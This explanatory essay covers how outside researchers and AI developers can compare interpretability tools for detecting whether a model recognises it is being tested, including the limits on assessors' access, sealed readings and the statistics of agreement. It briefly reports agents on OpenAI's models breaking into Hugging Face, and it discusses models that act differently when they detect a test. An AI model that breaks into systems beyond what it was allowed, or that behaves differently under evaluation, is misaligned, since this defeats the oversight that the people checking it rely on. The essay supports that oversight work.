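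Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) says the details of Goodfire's assessment are the vaguest of the four because the promised "deep access" is undefined. The wider complaint is that the assessments fall short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators in September. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors' scopes are very narrow, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, accused the company of quietly retreating from Altman's promise.

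OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, one of its managers, defended the access, saying it covers some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use. The criticism continued after the work was announced. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (December 4, 2026) reports that Nightingale researchers think the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive finding.

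An outside team can fit a probe without Slack, but conversations with the developer's staff matter for comparing tools, because the team can't ask for the readings of an internal tool it has never heard of. Von Arx makes the general point that employees tell outside researchers what they are missing. Staff might know, for instance, that a probe gave strange results on one checkpoint, or that the developer changed its threshold last month.

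In October 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic had named Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but that the two were still working out what evaluators could access and how they would report. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish. For new firms, Anthropic reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them. It could therefore, in principle, hold back a new firm's report that an Anthropic tool had misread Claude.

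### Sending a protocol

A developer that doesn't want outside researchers on site could run their procedure for them. The researchers would send their prompts, the code for fitting and applying the readout, the choice of layer and tokens, and the threshold. The developer would return the scores. For a probe, 400 prompts would produce 400 numbers. The researchers could learn little from them about how the model works, so trade secrets are less of an obstacle than for an embedded team.

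The researchers then have to trust a run they didn't see. The developer could use the wrong checkpoint, or read the activation one token too early, and still return plausible numbers. It could also find a "bug" only when it dislikes the result. Some of these problems are easy to guard against:

- The researchers can include an open-weight model in the same job, run it themselves as well, and compare the two sets of scores. A match shows that the developer's copy of the code works.
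- They can hide duplicates among the prompts. The same prompt should get the same score apart from small rounding differences.
- They can add prompts that openly announce a test, so that a readout that fails even on these stands out.

These checks catch mistakes better than they catch deception, since a dishonest developer could run everything correctly and then alter a few scores.

A protocol is also a poor way to discover something unexpected. Devbunova found out what her probe was detecting only by rewriting some of the prompts and testing it again. A team inside the developer could do this the next day, but a team that had sent a protocol would have to negotiate another run. OpenAI describes its work with independent laboratories as open-ended testing in which outside teams apply their own methods. A fixed protocol isn't open-ended, but it makes the result harder to adjust afterwards.

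### Running the developer's tool on an open model

Researchers can examine a developer's method without negotiating with the developer by using an open-weight model. They can download one of Anthropic's released NLAs or compute the J-lens themselves. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of Anthropic's J-lens findings on an open-weight model. His work makes it less likely that those findings came from a programming error at Anthropic or a peculiarity of Claude. But it supports only the findings he replicated, and because he used the same formula, any weakness in the formula would affect both sets of results.

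The emotion vectors show that a method can work on another model while the meaning of its readings changes. Anthropic checked whether the emotion score at the assistant's position, where the model is about to reply, simply reflects the user's emotion. It reported a correlation of only r = 0.11 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a replication on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, the correlation was r = 0.63.

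A correlation of 1 means two quantities rise and fall in perfect proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Squaring the correlation, r, gives the share of the variation in one quantity that is linearly accounted for by the other. The user's emotion therefore accounts for about 40% of the variation in the assistant-position score on Llama and about 1% on Claude. If a desperate user writes to each model and the desperation score is high at the start of the reply, the score on Llama most likely reflects the user's desperation. That explanation is much weaker on Claude, where the score might depend more on the reply the model is preparing.

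The two models may differ in how they keep track of speakers. But a replication also requires its own stories and conversations, and a choice of layer in a model with a different number of layers. Any of these could have raised the correlation. Running the replication's exact procedure on Claude Sonnet 4.5 would be the obvious way to find out, but outsiders can't do this.

The same gap affects every attempt to validate a closed-model reading on an open model. Refitting a tool to a new model produces a new instrument with its own error rates. Applying the old rates to it assumes that both models represent the property in a similar way and that whatever confuses the tool is equally common in both. These assumptions are especially doubtful for evaluation awareness, because developers train their models on different tests and in different amounts. A probe could work well on a model that has a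 distinct representation of being tested, but detect only benchmark layout in a model that has none. The reverse is also possible, so a failure on Llama wouldn't prove that Anthropic's reading of Claude was wrong.

Open models let outsiders examine far more than the reading. Ai2, a research institute, publishes its models' weights and training materials. In September 2026, it described how Goodfire had used them to trace unwanted behavior to individual training examples and try targeted fixes. An outsider who doubts such an explanation can change the examples, retrain the model and see whether the behavior goes away. On a closed model, this would take access to the training data and permission to retrain, and very few outsiders are likely to get either.

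### Reanalyzing published readings

Developers sometimes publish readings from models that outsiders can't examine. Anyone can then ask whether the developer's interpretation is the best one, as Peiris suggests doing with the episodes in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. This requires almost no resources, and the readings come from the closed model. But because the developer's tool produced them, the outsider can offer another interpretation without adding an independent measurement.

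The main difficulty is that developers choose which cases to publish. In the earlier example of 1,000 transcripts, only nine of the tool's roughly 49 flags were right. If the developer published five of those nine as case studies, the tool would appear to be right every time, and reanalyzing the five could not reveal the other 44. Developers have good reasons to publish striking examples, but readers need the ordinary cases too to estimate the tool's error rate.

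### How the terms can bias a comparison

Even when an outside team can run its tool alongside the developer's on the same closed model, the terms of access can change the result without either side being dishonest.

The choice of transcripts strongly affects the measured agreement between two tools. Suppose the tools agree on 98% of 900 clear-cut transcripts and 60% of 100 ambiguous ones. Overall agreement is 94%, but it would be 98% if the developer supplied only clear-cut transcripts and 60% if the outside team requested only ambiguous ones. Access under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI covers agreed claims, specific models and set evaluation periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may also withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not just because it is unfavorable.

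Gaps in the material can also be accidental. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research later went to OpenAI to investigate. Reuters reports that they had planned to stay for two days but spent six there over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. A team with a single two-day visit would have had only the incomplete set.

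It also matters who sees the other side's readings first. Suppose the outside tool gives five transcripts scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the developer's tool flags the first three. With a threshold of 0.5, the tools agree on all five transcripts. With a threshold of 0.8, they agree on only three. An outside team that already knows the developer's flags can choose the threshold that confirms the developer's tool or the one that discredits it. Written descriptions leave even more room for interpretation. If an NLA produces the description "structured scenario with a clear correct answer", someone who has just seen a high probe score will be more inclined to count it as recognition of a test.

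A developer that can withhold disagreements can also make the published agreement rate higher than the true one. Suppose two tools agree on 180 of 200 cases, or 90%, and the developer removes 15 of the 20 disagreements as confidential. The published agreement rises to 180 of 185, or 97%. If readers know that 15 cases are missing, they can work out that the true figure is between 90% and 97.5%, so the right to publish the number of redactions is valuable even when the cases stay secret.

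Apollo has negotiated a similar right. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but Apollo can explain how the redactions affect those conclusions. What OpenAI employees tell Apollo is harder to publish. If an employee mentioned that an OpenAI tool had given the opposite reading, Apollo could report this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. According to Mowshowitz, Transluce can't publicly share any results about internal-only models.

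OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms changed quickly during the autumn. Reuters, citing two people with knowledge of the talks, reported that on October 5 both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

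Money can influence all of these decisions, and Goodfire has commercial ties to both Anthropic and OpenAI. Goodfire named Anthropic among the investors in its $50 million Series A, and IT之家, citing The Information, puts Anthropic's investment at $1 million. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* describes talks about OpenAI buying Goodfire in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI was trying to understand its security breaches. The proposed price was more than four times the $1.25 billion valuation that SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) had reported in February. The talks ended without a sale. According to The Information, Goodfire's managers thought the company might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers.

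Mowshowitz thinks the November agreement looks a lot like contract work. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) warn that assessors who depend on developers for income may lose their objectivity. They cite research showing that such incentives bias financial audits in favor of management. They also give the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts.

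For a comparison of tools, the direction of the bias is less obvious. A company that hopes to keep OpenAI as a customer has a reason not to embarrass it, but also a reason to show that its own product finds things OpenAI's tools miss. It would therefore welcome disagreements that favor its product. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which help readers judge a result but don't remove the incentive. An assessor can also feel pressure without being paid. METR and Redwood stood by their findings about the Hugging Face incident and praised the access they eventually received, but they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents had influenced their judgment about what to write and redact.

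### Sealed readings

Both sides can remove much of this influence by committing to their readings before either sees the other's. No AI developer appears to have done this with an outside interpretability team, but the procedure needs no new technology.

1. Both sides write down the question, the exact checkpoint, and what will count as a positive reading from each tool. OpenAI itself recommends that evaluation reports state what claim a test was designed to support. Each side then freezes its tool, including the threshold and any instructions for interpreting descriptions.
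2. They fix the cases. A random draw from an agreed pool keeps either side from choosing favorable ones. If ambiguous cases are rare, the draw can include extra ones, as long as the report gives the proportions. Every case receives a number.
3. The developer runs its tool on every case and seals the results. It does this first because the outside tool will probably run on the developer's computers, where employees could see its output.
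4. The outside team runs its tool without having seen the developer's readings, then seals its own results. Both sides record failures and blank readings too, so that inconvenient cases can't quietly disappear.
5. They open both files at the same time, and each side checks that the other's file matches its seal.
6. They publish every pair of readings. If the text of a case is confidential, they publish its number and the two readings without the text.

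The seal can be a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a file. Finding a different file with the same hash is practically impossible, so each side can publish its hash without showing its readings and later prove that it hasn't altered them. The file should also contain a long random string. Otherwise, someone could work out its contents by computing the hash of every possible file. For ten yes-or-no readings in a known format, there are only 1,024 possibilities.

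After the sealed readings are opened, both sides can argue about what the disagreements mean, lower a threshold or reread a description. They should report any new results separately, because they made the changes after seeing the answers. Suppose the sealed readings disagree on 30 of 200 cases and a revised threshold reduces this to 12. They should still publish 30 as the result and test the revised threshold on new cases.

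Sealing can't show that the developer loaded the checkpoint it named, or that the agreed pool was representative. An outside team with access to the developer's systems can check the checkpoint by comparing a hash of the model's weights with one recorded at release. The pool is harder to check. If the developer keeps the most worrying transcripts out of it, a random draw will leave them out too, so before the draw the outside team needs to see how the developer assembled the pool.

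## Ways to combine two readouts

Sealing the readings prevents either side from adjusting them afterwards, but it doesn't make them comparable. A probe might give a high score at the last token of a prompt, while an NLA description of a token halfway through the reply includes nothing about tests. Both readings could be right, because they come from different activations.

### What the two readings must have in common

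Both tools have to read the same checkpoint. Developers often have several versions of a model under one name, and a readout fitted to one version may not work on another. *Jacobian Lens Playground*, a public demonstration of the J-lens on open-weight models, leaves out lenses fitted only to a base model, which has not yet been trained as an assistant. Its makers say that using such a lens on the assistant version would make the lens invalid. Both tools must also receive exactly the same tokens, including the system prompt and the formatting around each message, because an extra line changes the activations that follow it.

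Layer and position are harder to match. An NLA reads one fixed layer, while a probe's developers usually pick the layer where it performs best. The simplest solution is to refit the probe at the NLA's layer, since a probe takes less compute to fit. Anthropic's released NLA for the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B reads layer 53, so an outside team can fit its probe there too, even if the probe would do slightly better elsewhere. Otherwise the two sides need to agree in advance on how to compare readouts from different layers or positions. For example, the probe could flag a transcript if it passes its threshold at the last prompt token, and the NLA could flag it if at least three of 50 descriptions from the reply mention a test. The two sides would then compare results for the whole transcript, and a disagreement might only mean that the model began to represent the situation as a test after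 it started to reply.

The last requirement is a single claim that readings from both tools can support or contradict, such as "at this point, the model represents the current conversation as a test". "The model is suspicious" is too vague because it doesn't specify which readings would count against it. Even two lenses can measure different things about the same activation. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) contrasts the J-lens, which measures an activation's local effect on the output, with lenses trained to predict the model's eventual output. A trained lens can skip over intermediate steps. If the J-lens ranks "Texas" first and a trained lens ranks "Austin" first, the model may be working out the capital of Texas.

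### Reducing a paragraph, a word list and a score

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a second language model to judge whether an NLA's paragraph affirms the claim. A yes-or-no verdict discards a lot of information, because it could be yes whether one snippet in five mentions a test, the description calls the text "possibly" an evaluation, or the document itself is about evaluations. Counting how many neighboring tokens produce the same claim preserves some of this information.

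A negative result is even less clear. If the description doesn't mention a test, the activation may contain no such information, or the verbalizer may have used its few snippets for something else. A strange claim is not necessarily an error either. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* calls a description that mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe implausible but not false, because nobody can rule out that it reflects the underlying computation. A comparison should therefore record whether an NLA's description affirms a claim, denies it or doesn't mention it. Denials will probably be rare.

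For the J-lens, researchers choose a list of relevant words and calculate a score from how the lens rates them. Whether the tool seems to work can depend on which words they choose. Donnelly and colleagues scored the same J-lens with Anthropic's readout and with a difference score based on an extended word list, then measured how well each score predicted whether their model would print the marker that signals it has recognized a test.

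| Benchmark | AUC with Anthropic's readout | AUC with the extended list |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| BBH | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Triggers | 0.446 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 |

Both columns come from the same lens, model and position (just before the reply). An outside team that used only the first readout might have concluded that the J-lens barely detects test recognition. Reducing the readout to a score also discards which words produced that score.

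Converting a probe score to a yes or no takes only a threshold, but this discards how far the score is from the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both become a yes. Most of the loss occurs earlier, when the probe's makers choose the labeled examples that determine its direction, because the score ignores everything that doesn't lie along that direction. A probe also returns a number for every input, even one unlike anything its makers fitted it on, so some scores far below the threshold may deserve no more weight than an NLA's failure to mention something.

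### Side by side

The most direct design runs both tools on the same activations and records both readings for each activation. It can reveal cases where the readings differ, but it provides little evidence about information that neither tool can detect or that is stored outside those activations.

In *Reading Is Not Using*, a preliminary draft from August 2026, Liu and Liu used this design on an open-weight model acting as a financial analyst. For each of twelve US companies, they wrote a risk disclosure, such as a payment owed under a settlement, and inserted it into a company filing. For comparison, they replaced the disclosure with neutral text of the same length. They then added unrelated material to lengthen the filings from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens.

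In the shortest filings, the disclosure raised the model's probability of recommending a sale by 3.2 percentage points. By 32,000 tokens, its effect was no larger than that of inserting neutral text. But when the researchers asked about the disclosure directly, the model found it for all twelve companies at 128,000 tokens. To see where the disclosure lost its influence, they applied a J-lens and a set of SAE features for concepts such as default and litigation at both the disclosure and the last token before the recommendation.

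| Reading | 2,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-lens at the disclosure: median rank of the best risk word | about 80 | about 52 | about 67 |
| SAE features at the disclosure: strength relative to neutral filings | about 60 times | about 30 times | about 30 times |
| J-lens at the decision: median rank of the best decision word | 68 | 454 | 533 |
| SAE features at the decision: difference from neutral filings | none detected | none detected | none detected |

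A lower rank number means the word is nearer the top of the list. Both tools detected the risk at the disclosure in filings of every length, but at the decision neither detected anything specific to the disclosure. The J-lens showed the model's pending answer becoming harder to read as filings grew longer, but this happened equally in neutral filings.

The agreement at the disclosure is useful because the lens measures whether words are readable, while the SAE contrast measures whether selected concepts are active. But the two results may not come from the same activation. Liu and Liu describe the lens result at a "reading layer" and the SAE contrast at an "encoding layer". If these are different layers, the tools agree only on the position in the document.

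The two negative results at the decision are much weaker evidence. At 2,000 tokens, neither tool could find the disclosure at the last token, but it was changing the recommendation, so the model must have been using it. To find out how, Liu and Liu transplanted the model's memory, a compressed running summary of everything it has read, which it keeps in addition to its activations. When they replaced the summary from the risky filing with the one from the neutral filing, about 65% of the disclosure's influence disappeared. The reverse transplant produced 44% of that influence in a filing that didn't contain the disclosure.

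The transplant itself disturbs the model. Swapping summaries between two neutral filings also moved the result, by an average of 37% of the removal effect, but in no consistent direction. The real transplants worked as expected for ten of the twelve companies. Liu and Liu therefore treat the readings at the decision as reflecting the limits of what their two tools can detect there, and don't claim the information is absent.

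### In sequence

Running every tool on every case can take a lot of compute. A sequential design runs the first tool on all the cases and the second only on those the first selects. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues estimate awareness from 50 NLA descriptions per transcript. At about 500 tokens per description, this requires generating about 25,000 tokens per transcript, or 25 million for 1,000 transcripts.

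Suppose ten of the 1,000 transcripts are real cases of test recognition, and a probe that takes little compute screens all 1,000. If the probe has a true-positive rate of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.1, it flags eight real cases and 99 others on average. Running the NLA on those 107 transcripts would take about 2.7 million tokens, almost 90% fewer than running it on all 1,000.

Running the NLA only on flagged transcripts makes this saving possible, but it leaves out the two real cases that the probe missed. A random sample of unflagged transcripts can reveal such misses, but it has to be large. A sample of 100 of the 893 unflagged transcripts would include at least one of the two missed cases only about one time in five. Including some unflagged transcripts also keeps whoever interprets the NLA's descriptions from assuming that every case already looked suspicious.

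Researchers can also use the first tool to choose a hypothesis to test with the second method. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another foreign language to a prompt entirely in English. In one case, NLA descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the prompt's mention of vodka to champagne, and the model still replied in Russian. In five transcripts involving five languages, the descriptions referred to the eventual language well before the model used it.

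This led the team to inspect the training data, where they found prompts translated into English with answers still in the original language. The NLA didn't have to be accurate in every detail, because the team could check its suggestion against the training data. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a public review that Anthropic asked him to write, Neel Nanda expects the J-lens to be useful in the same way, as a limited tool for generating hypotheses about unusual behavior. Evaluation awareness is harder to check this way, because training data usually doesn't record whether the model recognized a particular prompt as a test.

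### Splitting an activation before reading it

In a nested design, one tool splits an activation into parts and the other reads each part. The output shows which part carries the information. But if the first tool splits the activation badly, the conclusion will be wrong even if the second reads every part correctly.

Pranav Viswanath nested two of Anthropic's methods in this way on Llama-3.3-70B to test whether an NLA could read concepts that the model couldn't report. He made vectors for 24 concepts, such as elephants, secrecy and betrayal. For each, he asked the model to "tell me about" the word, took the activation at the last token, and subtracted the average activation for 100 baseline words.

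He then fitted a J-lens at the NLA's layer and used it to split each concept vector v:

J part = P(r) · v

remainder = v − P(r) · v

P(r) keeps only the part of v that lies along the r leading directions of the J-lens matrix. Viswanath rescaled this J part and the remainder to the length of v and injected each separately into the model's activations. Each time, he asked the model whether it recognized an injected thought, and he also gave the activation to the NLA. With r = 2,000, the model named the concept from the J part 80% of the time and never from the remainder, while the NLA named it from either part almost every time.

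The controls make it unlikely that the NLA was simply guessing. It named no concept when he injected nothing or a random direction, whether that direction lay inside or outside the J part. When he injected the vector for France but labeled it "ocean", the NLA still described France. On the same neutral text, it named the concept in 46% of cases with a weak injection and in none without one, so its near-perfect score depends on strong injections. Some of its descriptions contained invented details, including a reference to Batman.

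A bigger problem is that Viswanath chose the value of r after seeing the results. He started with r = 200 and six concepts, and the probability that the model would answer "yes" seemed to support his idea. When he extended the test to 16 concepts, the result reversed, and the model named the remainder's concept half the time but never named the J part's. He also found that random directions inside the J part produced a "yes" more readily than real concepts did, so he switched to counting named concepts. He then tried a range of values for r and chose 2,000 because it gave the cleanest separation. This is reasonable exploration, but the contrast between 80% and zero needs to be tested on new concepts with r fixed beforehand.

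The split also probably doesn't separate what Viswanath wanted it to. The J-space of *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* contains only combinations of a few J-lens vectors, not everything along the matrix's leading directions. Activations in Llama-3.3-70B have 8,192 dimensions, so a random vector would have about 24% of its squared length in a subspace of 2,000 dimensions. The concept vectors had about 30% there, not much more. In a comment on the work, Viswanath says he found no sharp cutoff.

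The remainder also strongly affected the output. Over 32 trials, injecting it raised the log-probability of the concept's word by an average of 13.7 to 21.1 nats, depending on the setting. Even an increase of 13.7 nats makes the word nearly a million times more likely. Viswanath takes this as evidence that the remainder influences the model even though the model can't report it. But the J-lens is supposed to capture what makes a model likely to say a word, so the result also suggests that the split left some of that content in the remainder.

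To try to rule out another explanation, that the remainder was merely a weaker signal, he joined the J part of one concept to the remainder of another. The NLA named both concepts in all 12 trials. The model named a concept in only three, each time the one from the J part. If it had been equally likely to name either concept, all three would have come from the J part one time in eight.

Nanda wrote in his review that he was not confident enough in NLAs to trust them as ground truth for Anthropic's case studies. Viswanath answers that injecting a concept provides the ground truth, since the experimenter knows what he injected. That supports the NLA's ability to name strong, artificially added concepts. He acknowledges that the next step is to test naturally occurring activations, such as those produced when a model recognizes an evaluation. He made a preliminary attempt on a natural task,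 counting the characters in a line. The J-lens can recover the count, but the NLA gave only vaguer statements, some of them invented.

### Changing an activation and measuring the result

A crossed design uses one tool to change an activation and the other to measure the effect. It requires more access than reading alone, because the researchers must intervene while the model runs, but it can show whether the information one tool finds affects the information the other finds.

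There is a trap when both tools are linear. Suppose a researcher adds the developer's direction v, with strength α, to an activation h and then applies an outside probe with direction w to the same activation. The probe's score changes by

w · (h + αv) − w · h = α(w · v)

If a researcher steers the model along one direction and applies a linear probe at the same layer and token, the change in the probe's score depends only on the two directions and the steering strength. The researcher could calculate it without running the model, so a rising score is not evidence that the model uses either direction. To learn anything about the model, the researcher has to apply the probe at a later layer or token, or measure the model's behavior.

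Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, show how far the probe's score and the model's behavior can come apart. They took a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Google, and used an SAE with 16,384 features to split its score:

w · h ≈ sum over features of (strength of the feature) × (w · direction of the feature)

They ranked the features by how closely each one's direction aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to it. The two lists shared only two of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200. The overlap in the top 200 is well above the two or three expected by chance, but most of the features closely aligned with the probe seemed to have much less influence on the model's choice.

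The team then removed features while the model answered factual questions under an instruction to deceive. Removing features that were on both lists changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing an equal number of features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. But removing the probe-only features moved the probe's score about five times as much as removing the shared ones. The gap in behavior was smaller on data the team had not used for ranking, where removing shared features changed 12.2% of answers and removing probe-only features changed 8.5%.

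These interventions didn't make the model more honest. In one set of 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four from "False" to "True", regardless of which answer was correct. The features clearly influence the answer, but a researcher who only counted changed answers could mistake a push toward "False" for control over lying.

J-lens vectors are well suited to crossed experiments because, as Barez and colleagues note, they can be used for interventions, which is largely untrue of older lenses. In one of Anthropic's procedures, researchers measure how far an activation extends along the vectors for two words, swap the two values and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. An outside team could swap "test" and "real" at one layer and apply its own probe several layers later. If the probe's score changed much more than after swapping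 two unrelated words, the information the J-lens reads would probably feed into whatever the probe detects. The team could also steer with the probe's direction and check whether a J-lens at a later layer ranks words about testing higher.

Strong interventions can produce misleading results. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steer with the difference Δ between an edited and an original NLA description, they set the strength relative to the activation's own length:

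new activation = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

At α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation. Too large an α can put the model in a state it never reaches on its own, where neither tool has been tested. Adding random vectors of the same length is a useful control, and so is checking that the output still makes sense. When Tiwari and colleagues removed their shared features, the activation lost 5.7% of its length on average, and the model still answered "True" or "False" every time. Their random control was less strict because it matched the number of features removed but not the size of the change. It hardly altered the model's output probabilities.

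### When one flag is enough

Whichever design they use, the two teams need a rule for turning two readings into one verdict. Under one rule, a case counts only if both tools flag it. Under the other, a flag from either is enough. Let t₁ and t₂ be the tools' true-positive rates. If their errors are independent, the combined rates are

both must fire: t₁ × t₂

either suffices: 1 − (1 − t₁)(1 − t₂)

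The same formulas give the combined false-positive rates. The two tools' results have to be independent among the real cases and, separately, among the others. The table applies the rules to the earlier example of 1,000 transcripts, ten of them real cases, for two tools that each have a true-positive rate of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.1.

| Rule | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Real cases flagged | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
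|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tool alone | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| Both must fire | 0.64 | 0.01 | 6.4 | 9.9 | 39% |
| Either suffices | 0.96 | 0.19 | 9.6 | 188.1 | 5% |

For screening, it is better to flag a transcript when either readout flags it. A reviewer would have to read about 198 transcripts instead of 1,000 and would miss fewer than one real case on average. Most of the flags would be wrong, but the reviewer would lose only the time it takes to read those transcripts.

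An accusation, such as a public claim that a model recognized a particular safety test, calls for the both-must-fire rule, which cuts false flags from 99 to about ten. When real cases are this rare, a transcript that both tools flag is still probably a false alarm, so the accuser needs further evidence. If half of the transcripts were real cases, about 98% of the joint flags would be right. These figures assume that the tools' errors are independent. If the tools always made the same mistakes, either rule would leave the detection rate at 0.8 and the false-alarm rate at 0.1.

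A low false-positive rate can also make a useless second tool look valuable. If the second tool were a coin toss, requiring both tools to flag a case would halve the false-positive rate from 0.10 to 0.05 and the true-positive rate from 0.80 to 0.40, so a flag would be no more likely to be right than before.

A fairer comparison is with one tool whose threshold is set to give the same false-positive rate as the pair. If the tool's scores follow bell curves of equal width for real cases and for other cases, tightening its threshold to a false-positive rate of 0.01 would give a true-positive rate of about 0.42, compared with 0.64 for the pair. Loosening it to a false-positive rate of 0.19 would give about 0.89, compared with 0.96. The second tool therefore improves both kinds of decision if the two tools' errors are independent.

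The choice of rule also determines how much power each side has. If a developer screens cases by requiring both tools to flag them, the outside tool's warnings count only when the developer's own tool agrees, and nobody will examine the cases that only the outside tool flagged. The two sides can avoid this by reviewing every case that either tool flags, and making public claims only about cases that both flag and that further evidence supports.

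## What agreement between the two shows

An outside team's probe and a developer's NLA might both flag a transcript as one in which the model recognized a test. If the two tools tend to go wrong for different reasons, they would both be wrong about the transcript only by coincidence. The philosopher William Wimsatt built a general account of scientific evidence on this idea. In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), he calls a result robust when several independent methods lead to it.

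In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), Ian Hacking describes small dark spots, called dense bodies, that an electron microscope shows in blood platelets. The spots could be artifacts of the microscope, but a fluorescence microscope, which works by an unrelated physical process, shows the same spots in the same places. Hacking argues that it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if two such different processes kept producing the same false pattern.

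If a probe and an NLA keep flagging the same transcripts, they are probably detecting something that really is in the activations, because a quirk of the probe's training prompts would rarely coincide with a false detail in the NLA's output. But their agreement doesn't show what that something is. It could be the layout of a benchmark, in which case both tools are working correctly and the mistake is to interpret what they detected as recognition of a test.

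Wimsatt also describes a case in which results that agreed only looked independent. Several mathematical models of group selection (evolution through competition between whole groups) seemed to show that it has little effect, but the models shared simplifying assumptions that biased them toward that result. Agreement between readouts could mislead in a similar way, since an NLA and a probe start from the same list of numbers.

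### Two tools and two properties

The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to detect this problem in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). Researchers measure at least two properties, each with at least two methods, and put the correlations in one matrix. Two measures of the same property should correlate strongly. Measures of different properties should correlate less, even when they use the same method. Otherwise the scores may mostly reflect the method, or something else that affects all the measures.

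For evaluation awareness, benchmark layout is an obvious second property. The outside team would fit one probe for test recognition and another for layout, and a grader would score the NLA's descriptions for each. The table uses invented numbers to show two possible results.

| Correlation between | Reassuring result | Worrying result |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's test score and NLA's test score | 0.60 | 0.60 |
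| Probe's test score and probe's layout score | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| NLA's test score and NLA's layout score | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Probe's test score and NLA's layout score | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The first row is the same in both columns, so a team that reported only how well the two tools agree about tests could not tell the two results apart. In the worrying result, the probe's test score agrees with the NLA just as closely about layout as about tests.

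Real benchmarks usually have benchmark layouts, so on ordinary data even two perfect tools would show a high correlation between the properties. Devbunova's four kinds of prompt, in equal numbers, would remove that correlation, because half of the tests and half of the ordinary requests have each layout. No published study appears to report such a matrix for two readouts of a closed model.

### How much a second positive adds

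Suppose the model recognized a test in 50 of 1,000 transcripts, a base rate of 5%. Each tool has a true-positive rate of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.1. One tool alone correctly flags 40 transcripts and wrongly flags 95, so a flagged transcript has about a 30% chance of being a real case. If the tools' errors are independent, both flag 32 of the real cases and, on average, 9.5 of the others, so a transcript flagged by both has a 77% chance of being a real case.

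To allow for dependent errors, let ρ be the correlation between the tools' yes-or-no results given the true state. That means computing it among the real cases and, separately, among the others. With true-positive rate t and false-positive rate f, the probabilities of a joint flag are

T = P(both flag | real case) = t² + ρ·t(1 − t)

F = P(both flag | not a real case) = f² + ρ·f(1 − f)

The first term on each line is what independence would give, and the second is the extra overlap. (If the tools have different rates, t₁t₂ replaces t², and the square root of t₁(1 − t₁)t₂(1 − t₂) replaces t(1 − t). The same goes for f.) With base rate b, Bayes' theorem gives

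P(real case | both flag) = bT ÷ (bT + (1 − b)F)

At ρ = 0.5, T is 0.72 and F is 0.055. The tools jointly flag 36 real cases and about 52 others, so the chance that a joint flag is right falls to about 41%.

| Correlation given the true state | Real cases both flag | Other cases both flag | Joint flags that are right | Transcripts on which the tools agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.0 | 9.5 | 77% | 81% |
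| 0.1 | 32.8 | 18.1 | 65% | 83% |
| 0.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 56% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 36.0 | 52.3 | 41% | 91% |
| 1 | 40.0 | 95.0 | 30% | 100% |

Even a correlation (ρ) of 0.1 between the tools' mistakes nearly doubles the number of false joint flags. Here, the increase in agreement from 81% to 91% comes entirely from shared mistakes, so the joint flags become less trustworthy even though the higher figure sounds better. The researchers can't calculate ρ from their results, because they would have to know which transcripts are the real cases. They can estimate it on models with planted states if they assume that the estimate carries over.

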